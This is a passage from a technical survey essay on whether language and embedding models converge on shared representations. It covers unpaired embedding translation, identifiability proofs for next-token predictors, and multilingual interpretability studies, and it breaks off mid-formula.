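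| baking and football | 0.2 | X and Z | 0.2 |

For each possible assignment, the method multiplies the similarities that the assignment pairs up and adds the products. If football is X, cooking is Y and baking is Z, the sum is 0.64 + 0.01 + 0.04 = 0.69. If football is Y, cooking is X and baking is Z, the sum is 0.33. The method chooses the assignment with the highest sum.

Some of these matches will be wrong, so Dar repeats the clustering and matching 30 times. He then describes each text with 600 numbers, its similarities to the 20 cluster centers from each round. Because the matched clusters mostly correspond, these descriptions can be compared across the two models. For each text from the first model, the method finds the 50 texts from the second with the most similar descriptions and averages their vectors. The average points toward texts on similar subjects, so it is only a rough counterpart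 to the original text, but tens of thousands of such pairs are enough for the Procrustes method to fit a rotation.

The first rotation is poor, with an average cosine similarity of 0.22 to 0.44 between its output and the right vector, depending on the models. To improve it, the method rotates the first model's vectors, pairs each one with the average of its nearest neighbors in the second space, and fits a new rotation to these better pairs. It repeats these steps up to 100 times. A final round uses 500 larger groups of texts to correct any remaining bias. Each update averages the old matrix with the new one, so the final matrix is only approximately a rotation.

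Dar used 60,000 passages from Natural Questions, held back 8,192 for testing and divided the rest between the two models. One run took less than ten minutes on an ordinary processor. Top-1 accuracy was between 96% and 100% in all 20 translation directions. From gtr to e5, for example, it was 98%, compared with 84% for vec2vec. The only difficult pair, gtr and gte, needed 30 clusters instead of 20, and even then accuracy was occasionally about 90%.

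This is stronger evidence for a shared structure than vec2vec's results, even though the method is much simpler. A flexible network can distort one set of points until it fits another, but a rotation preserves the distances between points. If one rotation, or something close to it, brings nearly every unseen passage nearer to its counterpart than to 8,191 others, most of the agreement between the two spaces must have existed before the rotation.

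The spaces still differ after the refinement, with an average cosine similarity between 0.49 and 0.71 for the translated vectors and the right ones. At 0.7, the translated vector accounts for about half of the right vector's squared length, and at 0.5 for a quarter. That is plenty for recognizing a passage, because random vectors with 768 numbers usually have cosine similarities within a few hundredths of zero. But recognizing passages isn't enough to show that encoders learn "nearly the same representations". Dar's figures are lower than those of vec2vec partly because Dar subtracts the average vector, which makes up 30% to 70% of a typical vector's length.

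Others have found that rotations work more widely. *Unsupervised Latent Space Alignment with Hyperspherical Geodesic Matching* (2026) reports that geometry alone is often enough to find a rotation, across several datasets and types of data. Schnaus, Dagès and colleagues, in *Shared Geometry as a Rosetta Stone*, matched clusters much as Dar did to align images with captions, using DINOv2 for the images and the language model Qwen3-8B for the captions. Their alignment is coarse, in that an image ends up near captions about the same kind of thing but not reliably near its own. Such matches can also be fragile. In *From Pairwise to Collective*, Yin, Mao and colleagues (2026) found that an average of about 15% of the candidates were closer than the right one when they aligned each pair of vision and text models separately, compared with 1% when they pooled many models of each type first.

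Easy translation between embedding models threatens privacy. Jha and colleagues reconstructed text from the translated vectors of 50 company emails. For the best pairs of models, this text revealed information about 80% of the emails, as judged by GPT-4o.

### When the shape doesn't settle the match

In the three-cluster example, swapping cooking and baking lowers the sum only from 0.69 to 0.68. If football were equally similar to both, the two assignments would have the same sum, and more computation would not show which is correct.

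Xu and Kanan (2026), in *More Data Cannot Break a Symmetry*, state the general rule. Let D₁(i, j) be the distance between items i and j in one space and D₂ the distances in the other. An unpaired method looks for the matching π that makes this sum as small as possible:

L(π) = sum over all i and j of ( D₁(i, j) - D₂(π(i), π(j)) )²

Suppose some relabeling σ of the first space's items leaves all of its distances unchanged. Applying σ before π only reorders the terms in the sum, so the total is the same. The distances can then identify the right matching only up to such relabelings, however much data we have. For example, nine colors spaced evenly around a color wheel have 18 such relabelings (nine rotations, each with or without a reflection), and only one gives every color its correct name.

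Xu and Kanan simulated such a ring and gave the matching program 64 times as many attempts, but it did no better. They then tried two sets of nine colors on 93 representations from vision models. The match went badly wrong for 75% of the representations when the hues were evenly spaced, and for 2% when the set was deliberately irregular.

Language has regular patterns of this kind too. If the months were evenly spaced around a circle, a program that had only that circle could not tell January from April. The rest of the vocabulary probably solves this problem, because seasonal words such as "ski" can be identified by their many other neighbors.

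A cloud of points can be ambiguous even when no two points are interchangeable. The extreme case is a perfectly round cloud, which looks the same after any rotation. *DSReg* (2026) describes this problem for Gaussian data (a bell curve in every direction), where a rotation could mix up an object's position with the lighting without changing the distribution. Unequal spread rules out most of these rotations, but flipping a Gaussian cloud along one of its main axes still leaves it unchanged. If praise and complaint were mirror images in this way, a translator could turn one into the other without raising the adversarial loss.

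Li (2026), in *Same-State Pairs Make One JEPA Proof of the Platonic Representation Hypothesis Vacuous*, explains what can resolve the ambiguity. For vectors of k numbers, k paired examples in general position determine the rotation. Without pairs, the components of the data have to be independent and have distinguishable, non-Gaussian shapes. One might be lopsided and another have long tails. In a simulation with such components, a program matched them correctly every time, though the sign of each could still be flipped. When all the components had the same shape, it was right 31% of the time, close to the 33% expected from guessing. Li also cites *Identifiable alignment of unpaired representations* by Syrota and colleagues (2026), which uses the symmetries of the data to characterize when unpaired alignment has a unique answer. The same problem arises when a program turns sketches into photos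 by matching distributions, as the image method CycleGAN does. Shrestha and Fu (2024), in *Towards Identifiable Unsupervised Domain Translation*, look for ways to guarantee the intended result. vec2vec borrows much of its design from such methods.

The high test scores show that embeddings of passages from Natural Questions lack such symmetries and form a cloud irregular enough to allow only one good match. Jha and colleagues and Dar trained their translators without pairs but tested them with pairs, so a translator that had settled on a plausible but wrong match would have scored close to zero. A true symmetry would make every method fail, but Dar's method succeeded on the same pairs of models where vec2vec runs had failed, and with far less data, so those failures came from vec2vec's search. Dar didn't test CLIP, so vec2vec's failures there could come from either a symmetry or the search.

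### From translation to a space "inherent in human language"

The vec2vec experiments show that several text-embedding models arrange English passages in similar ways. They don't establish that the arrangement comes from the language, because these models have a lot else in common. The forum's confident reply treated them as proof that human language contains a latent space.

The encoders were trained in similar ways. All of them learned from pairs of related texts, and their training data probably overlaps, since public collections of questions and answers are an obvious source of such pairs. Jha and colleagues argue on their project page that the shared structure is "not just a property of the training data", because the translators also work on tweets and medical records. But this argument only concerns the data used to train vec2vec, and the encoders may all have learned from the same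 tweets. Jha and colleagues also mention that their translation preserved the disease name "alveolar periostitis", which never occurs in vec2vec's training data, but it may well occur in the encoders' training data.

The training objective affects how closely models' representations align. Balestriero and LeCun (2026), in *Proving and Improving the Platonic Representation Hypothesis with JEPAs*, trained a text model to give matching representations to different descriptions of the same scene. With only 109 million parameters, it aligned with image models better than any ordinary language model they tried, the largest of which had 72 billion. Training on such pairs also needed 42 times fewer samples than next-token prediction to reach the same alignment. They offer a theorem to explain this, but Li objects that it assumes the crucial point, that training has only one solution apart from rotations.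 In the ideal case where both views fully determine the scene, two models could both train perfectly and still have nothing in common. The experimental ranking does not depend on the theorem.

Training on related pairs sharpens the shared structure, but it doesn't seem to create all of it. Balestriero and LeCun compare their model with language models on a test that matches photos from 100 categories to text without any paired examples. The best-scoring language model of up to 8 billion parameters had the right category among its top five matches 56% of the time, compared with 5% by chance and 64% for their own model. Next-token predictors had thus learned much of the same coarse structure without being trained on related pairs. The alignment of images with Qwen3-8B's captions also supports this. It suggests, too, that the phrase "inherent in human language" is too narrow, since a model trained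 only on pictures shares some of the structure.

Vec2vec's two training sets had no passages in common, but both were random samples of one English collection, so they covered the same topics in the same proportions. This greatly helps any method that matches distributions, and word matching failed without it even between English and Spanish. Schnaus and colleagues report that their coarse alignment also works when the images and captions come from different datasets, which is encouraging. A closer test for text embeddings would be to train vec2vec with news articles on one side and recipes and court rulings on the other, or with English on one side and Korean on the other. So far, the evidence supports a shared space for English passages on Wikipedia's range of topics.

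The LessWrong objection about word frequencies is harder to settle, although its simplest form doesn't apply. As Dar points out, methods that match word vectors often rely on a common word in one language tending to be common in the other, whereas a passage that occurs only once has no useful frequency. Length can't help much either, because all the training passages have 64 tokens. But a vector could still encode that its passage is full of rare words, or consists mostly of names and dates, and the clusters used as landmarks could reflect these properties as easily as themes.

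Tests of what the translated vectors contain give a partial answer. Jha and colleagues compared translated vectors of tweets with the second model's vectors for 19 topic names. The closest name was correct for 24% to 38% of tweets, about as often as when a single model embedded both the tweets and the names. A translator that matched only word frequencies would not be expected to put a tweet near the name of its topic. The results were much worse for medical records. When the two models had different base networks, a correct disease description was among the ten closest for 9% to 36% of records, compared with at least 76% without translation.

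The shared structure therefore includes meaning, at least at the level of topics. It may also include other things, such as a passage's particular names, numbers and turns of phrase, and these could explain much of a translator's ability to pick the exact passage out of 8,192. One test would be to give one model a passage and the other a paraphrase with different wording, along with decoys that use equally rare words to describe something else. If the translation still matched the paraphrase, word frequencies could hardly explain it.

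## Whether predicting text forces models into the same representation

Text-embedding models learn from pairs of related texts, so some agreement among them isn't surprising. Next-token predictors learn only to give good probabilities, and two of them could give identical probabilities from quite different internal vectors. Statisticians study this as a question of identifiability, meaning whether a model's predictions determine its internal representation and which changes to that representation would leave the predictions the same.

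### Different vectors, same predictions

Nearly all language models compute their predictions the same way in the end. The model turns the text so far, x, into a vector f(x), which is the activation after the last layer. It also has a fixed vector g(y) for every token y in its vocabulary. The probability that y comes next is proportional to

e^(f(x) · g(y))

Suppose f(x) is (1, 2) and g(y) is (3, 1), so their dot product is 3 + 2 = 5. Let A be a matrix that doubles the first number and halves the second. Its inverse transpose halves the first number and doubles the second. If we multiply f(x) by A and g(y) by the inverse transpose, we get (2, 1) and (1.5, 2), and their dot product is still 3 + 2 = 5. As with the word and context vectors of a PMI table, this works for any invertible matrix, because A and its inverse transpose cancel in the dot product. If we change all of a model's text vectors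 and token vectors this way, every prediction stays the same.

With two texts and two tokens, we can see what happens to the geometry:

| | First model | Second model |
|---|---|---|
| "The soup needs more" | (1, 2) | (2, 1) |
| "The truck needs more" | (2, -1) | (4, -0.5) |
| "salt" | (3, 1) | (1.5, 2) |
| "fuel" | (4, -1) | (2, -2) |

After the soup text, both models give "salt" a score of 5 and "fuel" a score of 2. After the truck text, both give "salt" 5 and "fuel" 9. If these were the only tokens, both models would give "salt" a probability of 95% after the soup text and "fuel" 98% after the truck text. But the cosine similarity between the two texts is 0 in the first model and 0.83 in the second, and between "salt" and "fuel" it is 0.84 in the first and -0.14 in the second. We couldn't determine which similarities are right by testing the models' predictions.

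### What equal predictions determine

*On Linear Identifiability of Learned Representations* (Roeder, Metz and Kingma, 2020) proves that, under one condition, linear changes like this are the only ones possible: if two such models have vectors of the same length and always make the same predictions, a single linear map turns one model's f into the other's.

The proof is short. For any two tokens a and b, the logarithm of the ratio of their probabilities is

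log [ p(a | x) / p(b | x) ] = f(x) · ( g(a) - g(b) )

Two models with the same predictions have the same left-hand side, so their right-hand sides must be equal too. Each pair of tokens therefore gives one equation that connects f₁(x) in the first model to f₂(x) in the second. If the vectors have M numbers, we need M pairs. Writing the differences g(a) - g(b) as the columns of a matrix L for each model, we get

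L₁ᵀ f₁(x) = L₂ᵀ f₂(x)

and if L₁ is invertible,

f₁(x) = (L₁ᵀ)⁻¹ L₂ᵀ f₂(x)

The matrix on the right doesn't depend on x, so the same map works for every text.

The condition, which Roeder and colleagues call diversity, is that the differences between token vectors point in M independent directions. The soup example fails it, because two tokens give only one difference, (1, -2). We could add any multiple of (2, 1) to a text's vector, and a different one for each text, without changing any prediction. For instance, moving the soup text from (1, 2) to (3, 3) raises the scores of "salt" and "fuel" to 12 and 9, which are still 3 apart. A third token, such as "time" at (1, 1), would rule this out. Real models have plenty of tokens. GPT-2 has about 50,000, while the vectors in its smallest version have 768 numbers.

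*All or None* (Marconato, Lachapelle and colleagues, 2024) drops both the diversity condition and the requirement that the two models' vectors have the same number of dimensions. If the models make equal predictions, a linear map is then guaranteed only between the parts of their vectors that affect the dot products. The other parts can differ in any way, including nonlinearly.

The title refers to properties that either all models with the same predictions have or none of them do. For example, the step from "easy" to "easiest" may be parallel to the step from "lucky" to "luckiest". In the part of the space that matters for prediction, this happens exactly when the log probability ratio of "easy" to "easiest" is a fixed multiple of that of "lucky" to "luckiest" after every possible text. This condition depends only on the predictions, so it holds in every model that shares them or in none.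 Under similar conditions, the same is true of some linear classifiers. If a linear function of a text's vector gives the probabilities that the model would answer "yes" or "no" to the question "Is the text written in English?" added after the text, then every model with the same predictions has such a function.

In the ideal case, then, two next-token predictors must recover the same structure up to a linear map. This is good theoretical support for the idea that models recover a shared structure. But matching up to a linear map is weaker than matching up to a rotation, because a linear map can change distances and angles, so predictions alone don't determine them.

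### Why two models might agree up to a rotation

If the representations of two next-token predictors turn out to differ by little more than a rotation, something besides their predictions must have caused it. Marconato and colleagues raise a similar puzzle about why researchers regularly see parallel directions when they plot the main directions of a model's vectors, even though equal predictions would allow distortions large enough to hide them. Perhaps the models happen to meet the diversity condition, or perhaps the training algorithm or the architecture favors some representations over others. Marconato and colleagues leave the choice between these explanations to future experiments.

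Regularization could have this effect. Developers often add a small penalty for large weights. Suppose the penalty were the sum of the squared lengths of all text and token vectors. In the soup example, this sum is 37 for the first model and 35.5 for the second, so training would favor the second. In general, the sum depends on A only through AᵀA, and if the text vectors and the token vectors each span the space, exactly one value of AᵀA minimizes it, so the remaining solutions differ only by rotations. However, the usual penalty applies to weights. The token vectors are weights, but the text vectors are the output of the whole network, so the penalty affects them only indirectly. Models trained on different texts could also have different best values of AᵀA.

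The architecture might help too. Many language models rescale the last activation to a standard length before comparing it with the token vectors. If the text vectors covered a sphere evenly, rotations would be the only linear maps that kept them on it. But the rescaling step usually also multiplies each coordinate by a learned factor, which stretches the sphere by different amounts in different models.

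The role of the optimizer, the procedure that adjusts the weights, is harder to assess. For word vectors, Karkada and colleagues got definite shapes by assuming a random starting point that stays balanced during training. Balestriero and LeCun also cite a proof of convergence for deep linear networks trained with stochastic gradient descent, a standard optimizer. Language models are far from linear, so neither result carries over directly.

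It is more obvious why text-embedding models would agree up to a rotation. The same encoder usually produces both vectors in each dot product, so only a rotation leaves the dot products unchanged, as with word vectors that serve in both roles. This may partly explain why Dar could translate between such models with something close to a rotation. It is also a reason not to assume that a rotation will be enough for the activations of next-token predictors.

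In October 2026, Balestriero and LeCun proved convergence up to a rotation for a different training method, the joint-embedding predictive architecture (JEPA), which they also used for their text model. A JEPA matches two views of a scene, such as two captions, and keeps its vectors equally spread in all directions, which rules out stretching. They describe next-token prediction as a JEPA with bad views, the beginning of a document and its continuation, and expect it to produce only partial agreement. In November, Li objected that the theorem assumes a single solution apart from rotations. This objection is strongest when both views always show exactly the same state. With 60 states and vectors of 8 numbers, the perfect solutions then form a 436-dimensional family, while the rotations of any one solution form only a 28-dimensional family, so the theorem is vacuous in this case. It has content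 if the pairs also link different but related states, but someone then has to show that the solution is unique apart from rotations, which the experiments don't do. The objection seems right, and even without it the theorem wouldn't show that next-token predictors agree up to a rotation.

### Whether the shared representation consists of human concepts

The theorems about equal predictions are only about how models relate to each other, so two models could share a representation perfectly even if it meant nothing to people. Marconato and colleagues point out that the steps between random strings such as "1fv0sywi" and "eq2op3te" could be parallel too.

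Liu, Gong and colleagues (2025), in *I Predict Therefore I Am*, try to connect the representation to human-interpretable concepts. They assume that hidden concepts c, such as the language or the sentiment, generate both the text so far and the next token:

p(x, y) = sum over c of p(x | c) p(y | c) p(c)

Each c is one complete combination of concepts. With two languages and two sentiments there are four combinations, and a text such as "Ce film est" ("This film is") makes the two French ones far more likely. Under several assumptions, Liu and colleagues derive that a model with perfect predictions has

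f(x) ≈ A [ log p(c | x) ] + b

where the brackets contain the log probabilities of all the combinations, A is a matrix and b is a constant vector. The text's vector is thus a linear function of how likely each combination is. This would explain why a change in one concept moves different texts in the same direction. It would also explain steering vectors, since adding such a direction would amount to changing the probability of the concept.

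The result would be remarkable if its assumptions held for real text. One assumption is that c accounts for every connection between the text and the next token. If a story introduces someone called Ingrid, the name is likely to come up again, so c has to include "the character is called Ingrid". It also has to include any unclosed bracket or unfinished rhyme. These are mathematically no different from sentiment, and the proof would work equally well if c consisted of patterns that no person could name. Liu and colleagues describe the concepts as human-interpretable, but the proof doesn't establish that they are.

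Liu and colleagues also assume that a text and its next token together almost determine c, while the next token alone reveals little about it. More exactly, the probabilities of the concepts must be nearly the same for every token in a chosen set, which has one more token than the vector has numbers. They argue that a token usually involves only a few concepts and each concept can produce many tokens. This is plausible for "the" and "of", but less so for "merci" and "thanks", which point to different languages. They acknowledge that the condition is hard to verify rigorously.

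Another problem is that the matrix A is built from the same differences between tokens that this condition requires to be small. As the error in the formula shrinks, the part that carries the concepts shrinks too, and the proof doesn't show that the error becomes small relative to that part.

Even if the formula is right, we may not be able to work backward from the vector to the concepts. With 27 yes-or-no concepts there are about 134 million combinations, but a typical vector has only a few thousand numbers, so many different sets of probabilities could give the same vector. Liu and colleagues show that a linear classifier can recover a single concept when the text makes one combination nearly certain. This result doesn't cover ambiguous texts, which may be the ones people most want help with.

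They tested this prediction on 27 yes-or-no concepts, using pairs of examples that differ in only one concept. For each concept, they computed the direction from one side of the pairs to the other and trained a linear classifier to tell the sides apart. In Llama, Pythia and DeepSeek models, each classifier pointed along its own concept's direction and much less along the others. That fits the theory, but even without it, a linear classifier tends to point along the difference between the groups it separates, and unrelated directions in a space of thousands of dimensions are usually nearly perpendicular.

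Liu and colleagues also used the classifiers to grade the features of sparse autoencoders. In three Pythia models, they looked for the feature that best matched the classifier's estimate for each concept. The average correlation was below 0.8 (1 would be perfect) for all four kinds of autoencoder. So those features recover the concepts only in part, even in the layer the theory covers.

### When predictions are only nearly equal

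Real models don't make identical predictions. Marconato and colleagues note that a model's limited vector length may keep it from matching the true probabilities of text. The formula also gives some probability to every sequence, even those that would never occur. Their theorem requires both models to have the same token vocabulary, but models from different companies often have different ones. They suspect the theorem extends to the tokens two models share, but haven't proved it.

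Nielsen, Marconato and colleagues (2025) prove in *When Does Closeness in Distribution Imply Representational Similarity?* that two models can have nearly equal predictions without having nearly equivalent representations. They measure the difference between predictions by the Kullback-Leibler (KL) divergence, which is the average of log(p/p′) over tokens drawn from the first model, where p and p′ are the probabilities that the first and second models give each token. It is zero only if the predictions are identical.

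A simple version of their construction has four tokens evenly spaced around a circle. In one model the order is "salt", "pepper", "fuel", "oil", and in the other it is "salt", "fuel", "pepper", "oil". Each text has a vector of length 1 that points straight at the token that should come next. The token vectors all have the same length, which we can vary:

| Length of token vectors | Probability of the right token | KL divergence |
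|---|---|---|
| 3 | 91% | 0.13 |
| 12 | 99.999% | 0.00007 |

With long token vectors, the two models' predictions are almost identical, but no linear map connects the models. The texts for "salt" and "fuel" point in opposite directions in the first model and are at right angles in the second, and every linear map keeps opposite vectors opposite. In a simulation of this kind, Nielsen and colleagues reduced the KL divergence from 0.89 to 0.0001, but the mean canonical correlation, which is 1 when a linear map connects two representations, stayed at about 0.001.

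The arrangement matters little in training because it affects only tiny probabilities. At length 12, the probability of "pepper" after a "salt" text is about six in a million in the first model and about four in a hundred billion in the second. The loss depends on the probability of the token that actually comes next, so this difference barely changes it.

Nielsen and colleagues therefore propose another distance, based on how much the models' log probabilities differ, which gives unlikely tokens much more weight. If this distance is at most ε and some technical conditions hold, the dissimilarity of the representations is at most 2Mε, where M is the number of entries in each vector and the maximum dissimilarity is 1. With 768 entries, the bound is therefore informative only if ε is below about 0.00065. The bound is a worst case, and in their experiments the actual dissimilarity grew more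 slowly than the bound allows.

They also looked for the problem in practice by training image classifiers on CIFAR-10, a set of small photos in ten categories. One model placed the cluster for trucks between automobiles and ships, and another placed it between automobiles and horses. The two models had almost the same test loss, 1.19 and 1.18, but the mean canonical correlation between their representations was only 0.55. Their predictions were far apart, with a KL divergence of about 1.1, so the experiment shows that equally good models can have different representations, which is a weaker point than the theorem makes. Each vector also had only two numbers, which left little room to place every category next to all the similar ones.

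Larger networks seem to learn more similar representations. In a simple classification task, Nielsen and colleagues found that networks with 256 units per layer had representations more similar to one another than networks with 16 did. Roeder and colleagues found the same trend in an image model as they raised the number of hidden units from 64 to 8,192, and similarity also rose with more training data.

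Text may constrain the vectors more than labeled photos do. After "I like", hundreds of tokens are plausible, and a model has to get all their relative probabilities about right to predict well. After "Once upon a", almost all the probability goes to "time", so the prediction constrains the other tokens very little. Open-ended passages like the first probably do the most to keep models' representations similar.

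### The layers before the last

All these theorems concern f(x), the vector after the last layer. An earlier layer affects the predictions only through the layers above it. If one layer transformed its output, even nonlinearly, and the next layer undid the change, the predictions would stay the same. Nielsen and colleagues describe identifiability for intermediate layers as an open problem.

Roeder and colleagues compared the layers of four sizes of GPT-2 on about 2,000 sentences. The vectors of the last hidden layer were much more linearly related between models than those of three earlier layers. The theorem would lead us to expect this, though the models differ in size and don't make identical predictions.

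This is inconvenient for interpretability, because much of what people want to read may be in the earlier layers. Liu and colleagues note that linear representations of concepts often appear in intermediate layers and sometimes weaken or change before the output. Explaining why models agree in those layers requires further assumptions about the text. *A Theory of Platonic Representations in Language Models* (Doshi, Zhou and colleagues, 2026), for example, proposes that text has a hidden hierarchy whose abstract levels all languages share.

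## Whether one model represents different languages in the same way

Researchers can test for shared structure in middle-layer activations more easily with one multilingual model than with two separate models. They can run an English sentence and its Chinese translation through the same network and compare the activations directly, without first fitting a map between two spaces. If the two activations are close, the model represents both sentences in the same place, which is a stronger result than arranging each language's sentences in a similar shape.

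### Translations, code and pictures in the middle layers

Wu, Yu and colleagues (2025), in *The Semantic Hub Hypothesis*, propose that language models represent Chinese, English, computer code and pictures in one shared space. The early layers would bring the input into this space, the middle layers would work there, and the last layers would convert the result into the right kind of output. The name comes from a theory in neuroscience that a "hub" in the brain combines information about meaning from separate regions, such as those for sight and hearing.

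To test this, they took 5,260 professionally translated pairs of English and Chinese sentences and compared the activations at the end of each sentence, layer by layer. Cosine similarities in these spaces are hard to interpret on their own, so they subtracted the average similarity of mismatched sentences. Translations were clearly more similar than mismatched sentences only in the middle layers, where their cosine similarity was sometimes above 0.8. This was true of two Llama models trained mostly on English, of Baichuan-2, trained mostly on Chinese, and of BLOOM, trained on a fairly balanced mix of languages. Pictures and their captions showed the same pattern, but more weakly, in models that process both.

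Code rarely has an exact English equivalent, so for code they used the logit lens, which predicts the next token directly from a middle layer's activation, skipping the remaining layers. A comma in a Python list such as "[1.0, 2.0," is usually followed by another item. But in the middle layers of Llama-2, the lens gave a higher probability to "and", which is how an English sentence might continue.

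Two activations could be close by accident, without the later layers making any use of it. Wu and colleagues therefore changed activations using English words while the model was processing something else. In one experiment, they added the difference between the activations for "Good" and "Bad" while Llama-3 continued Spanish or Chinese texts, then measured the sentiment of the continuations. For comparison, they did the same with the Spanish or Chinese words for "good" and "bad":

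| Text | Intended change | Sentiment before | With words in the text's language | With English words |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Spanish | more negative | 0.143 | 0.125 | 0.139 |
| Spanish | more positive | 0.143 | 0.175 | 0.159 |
| Chinese | more negative | 0.178 | 0.152 | 0.161 |
| Chinese | more positive | 0.178 | 0.153 | 0.179 |

Wu and colleagues call the steering across languages consistently successful, but this seems too generous. All four effects of the English words are smaller than the standard deviation between runs (0.02 to 0.03), and the last is practically zero.

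Their other interventions had much larger effects. Python's "range" function accepts either an end point alone or both a start and an end. When they added the difference between the token vectors for "start" and "end" at the opening parenthesis, Llama-2 switched from the first form to the second in up to 67% of 159 cases. In Chameleon, a model for images and text, they replaced the activations for a patch of one color with a vector made from the English words for colors. At the best layer, the model named the new color and still correctly named a second color they hadn't changed in over 80% of 48 cases. The second color is a good control because, if the inserted word had simply made the model repeat it, the model would have named that color incorrectly too. These are toy tasks, but they show that later layers can use an English word's vector in place of the activations for a color in a picture.

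### Whether the shared space is English

Earlier work by Wendler, Veselovsky and colleagues (2024), *Do Llamas Work in English?*, suggested that the middle layers lean toward English. They studied Llama-2, whose training text was about 90% English and 0.13% Chinese. They had it translate French words, such as "fleur" (flower), into Chinese and applied the logit lens at every layer. In the largest version, which has 80 layers, the probabilities were spread almost evenly over the whole vocabulary for the first 40. The English word was then the most likely until about layer 70, and the Chinese word overtook it only in the last ten layers.

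Wendler and colleagues suggest that the middle layers represent concepts, and that English words happen to be closest to those concepts because the model had so much English to learn from. They don't think the model translates from French into English and then from English into Chinese. They measured how closely the activations line up with the directions that token vectors occupy, on a scale where a typical token vector scores 100%. The activations scored about 20% through the middle layers and 30% at the end, so the logit lens doesn't show most of what they contain.

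The semantic hub study's comparison of models supports this. When Baichuan-2 processed English, the logit lens gave mostly Chinese tokens in the middle layers. In BLOOM, no language dominated and the closest tokens were mostly symbols with no clear meaning, but the representations of translations were still close together. So a model can have a shared space that doesn't lean toward any one language. When the space does lean, which language it leans toward seems to depend on the training data.

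How English the middle layers look also depends on the method. Bayazit, AlKhamissi and Bosselut (2026), in *Lingua Franca or Probing Artifact?*, compared the logit lens with a method that fits a Gaussian distribution to each language's activations and calculates which language a new activation most likely belongs to. They found more English with the logit lens than with the other method on the same activations. The gap was largest for moderately multilingual models such as Llama 3.1. They found little English with either method in Apertus, one of the most multilingual models they tested. Nobody knows the true answer for any activation, so they can't tell which method is more accurate.

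*Sparse Readout Prism* (2026) compared a lens fitted on English texts with one fitted on Chinese texts. When Qwen3.5-9B was given a Chinese prompt asking for the capital of the UK, the English lens produced "London" and the Chinese lens produced "伦敦" from the same activation. Across 80 prompts, the two lenses disagreed about the top token 51% to 80% of the time, depending on the layer. But in three of the four layers, the feature that contributed most to the top token's score was the same for both lenses on at least 70% of the prompts. The activation seems to have determined the concept, while the lens partly determined the language of the word.

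The shared space still reflects the languages a model was trained on, so neither "English" nor "neutral" describes it well. *Double Trouble* (2026) found that training a model on a second language as well as English changes where it places English concepts, and that on average the change is largest in the middle layers. But *Separating Syntax from Language* (2026) cites work which found that shared representations are largely independent of the mix of languages in training. The two findings are compatible if the mix changes the details of the space but not its broad arrangement.

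### Moving a concept from one prompt to another

Dumas, Wendler and colleagues (2024), in *Separating Tongue from Thought*, tested whether a concept and its language can be changed separately. They used activation patching, which means copying an activation from one run of a model into another run. In their first example, one prompt asks Llama 2 to translate the German word for "book" into Italian, and the other asks it to translate the French word for "lemon" into Chinese. They copied the activation at the end of the first prompt into the same layer at the end of the second, trying one layer at a time:

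| Layer of the copy | Output |
|---|---|
| 0 to 11 | "lemon" in Chinese |
| 12 to 16 | "lemon" in Italian |
| 17 to 31 | "book" in Italian |

Copying activations at layers 12 to 16 changes the output language but not the concept. At these layers, the activations at the end of the prompt already encode the output language, but not yet the concept from the word being translated.

Given this result, the model could still have one representation for the German "Buch" and another for the French "livre", with a separate routine for each pair of languages. To test this, Dumas and colleagues averaged the activations for the same concept from prompts in five different languages, and put the average in place of the activation for "lemon". The model translated the concept into Chinese more reliably than when the activation came from a single prompt. If each language had its own representation of "book",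 the average should have been a useless jumble. Averaging over different prompts in the same pair of languages didn't produce this improvement. They found the same improvement from averaging across languages in five other models, but they tested only simple concepts, not ones like the German "Waldeinsamkeit", the feeling of being alone in the woods.

A more recent result seems to contradict this. In *Where Are Language-Specific Features Represented in Multilingual LLMs?*, Martins and Dunn (2026) averaged the activations over each of 400,000 European Parliament sentences in Spanish, Portuguese and French, then found the center of each language's averages. In the middle layer of Llama 3.2 1B, 98% to 99% of sentences were closest to their own language's center, nearly the same share as in the first and last layers. They conclude that every layer contains a lot of language-specific information.

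Both findings can be true. Suppose the first number in an activation depends on the language and the second on the meaning:

| | Spanish | French |
|---|---|---|
| "The vote is tomorrow" | (3, 1) | (-3, 1) |
| "The fish is cold" | (3, -1) | (-3, -1) |

The centers are at (3, 0) for Spanish and (-3, 0) for French, so every sentence is closest to its own language's center. But a sentence's second number is the same in both languages. If we average the two versions of "The vote is tomorrow", the language cancels out and we get (0, 1), which is only the meaning. Martins and Dunn's test is very sensitive to a constant difference between languages, because averaging thousands of sentences removes nearly everything else. It shows that the language is easy to identify in every layer, but not that meanings are arranged differently in different languages.

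### Separate parts for language and meaning

The attention step in each layer consists of several heads that work in parallel. In *Translation Heads*, Lasnier, Zebaze and colleagues (2026) looked for the heads that matter for translating whole sentences. They gave each model five example translations followed by a new sentence, then spoiled the examples in one of two ways. In one version, they replaced the translations with correct ones in a mixture of other languages, so the examples no longer indicated the target language. In the other, they replaced the translations with unrelated sentences in the target language, so the examples no longer showed that the meaning should stay the same. For each head, they then restored its average activation from the unspoiled examples and measured how much more likely the correct next token became.

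They did this in Gemma, Qwen and Llama models, translating between English and ten other languages. Fewer than 1% of the heads had a large effect, and these were largely the same for all 20 translation directions. The two groups of heads were mostly separate. Of the heads in the top 5% for either group, 13% were in the top 5% for both.

Disabling about 1% of the heads in Gemma 3 12B had different effects depending on the direction:

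| Heads disabled | From English | Into English |
|---|---|---|
| language heads | the output mixes several languages, and quality collapses | the output stays English, and quality falls slowly |
| meaning heads | the model often repeats the source, and quality falls slowly | the output stays English, but quality collapses |

English seems to be the default output, which the language heads have to override. *Language Defaults Before Content* (2026) links failures of such control to "language confusion", in which a model writes fluently in a language the user didn't ask for.

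Lasnier and colleagues also added the heads' average outputs to a run whose prompt had no examples and no instruction to translate. With 1% of the heads in each group, the model translated about as well as it did with an explicit instruction. The vectors from the meaning heads worked even when they came from a different pair of languages, except for pairs that included Wolof, which the model handles poorly. Each vector is an average over many sentences, so it can't contain the meaning of any particular one, and it works more like an instruction to preserve meaning. This is evidence that the languages share an operation, which is different from evidence that they share a map of concepts.

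An interlingua is a language-neutral representation between a source text and its translation. In *The Interlingua Hypothesis*, Brinton, Brinkmann and colleagues (2026) looked for heads that carry the content itself. They replaced the source sentence with another and estimated how much each head contributed to the model's preference for the right translation. Some heads were among the top 20 contributors in all 56 translation directions between eight languages. Disabling the ten most helpful heads for a target language lowered translation quality about twice as much as disabling random heads from the same layers. These heads don't serve only translation, since disabling them also made the models worse at telling right from wrong answers on a multilingual test of general knowledge, though it had less effect on a test of grammar.

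If a model translates through an interlingua, the quality should depend on how well it handles each language and not on the particular pair. Brinton and colleagues therefore fitted the formula

quality(S, T) = a × score(S) + b × score(T) + c

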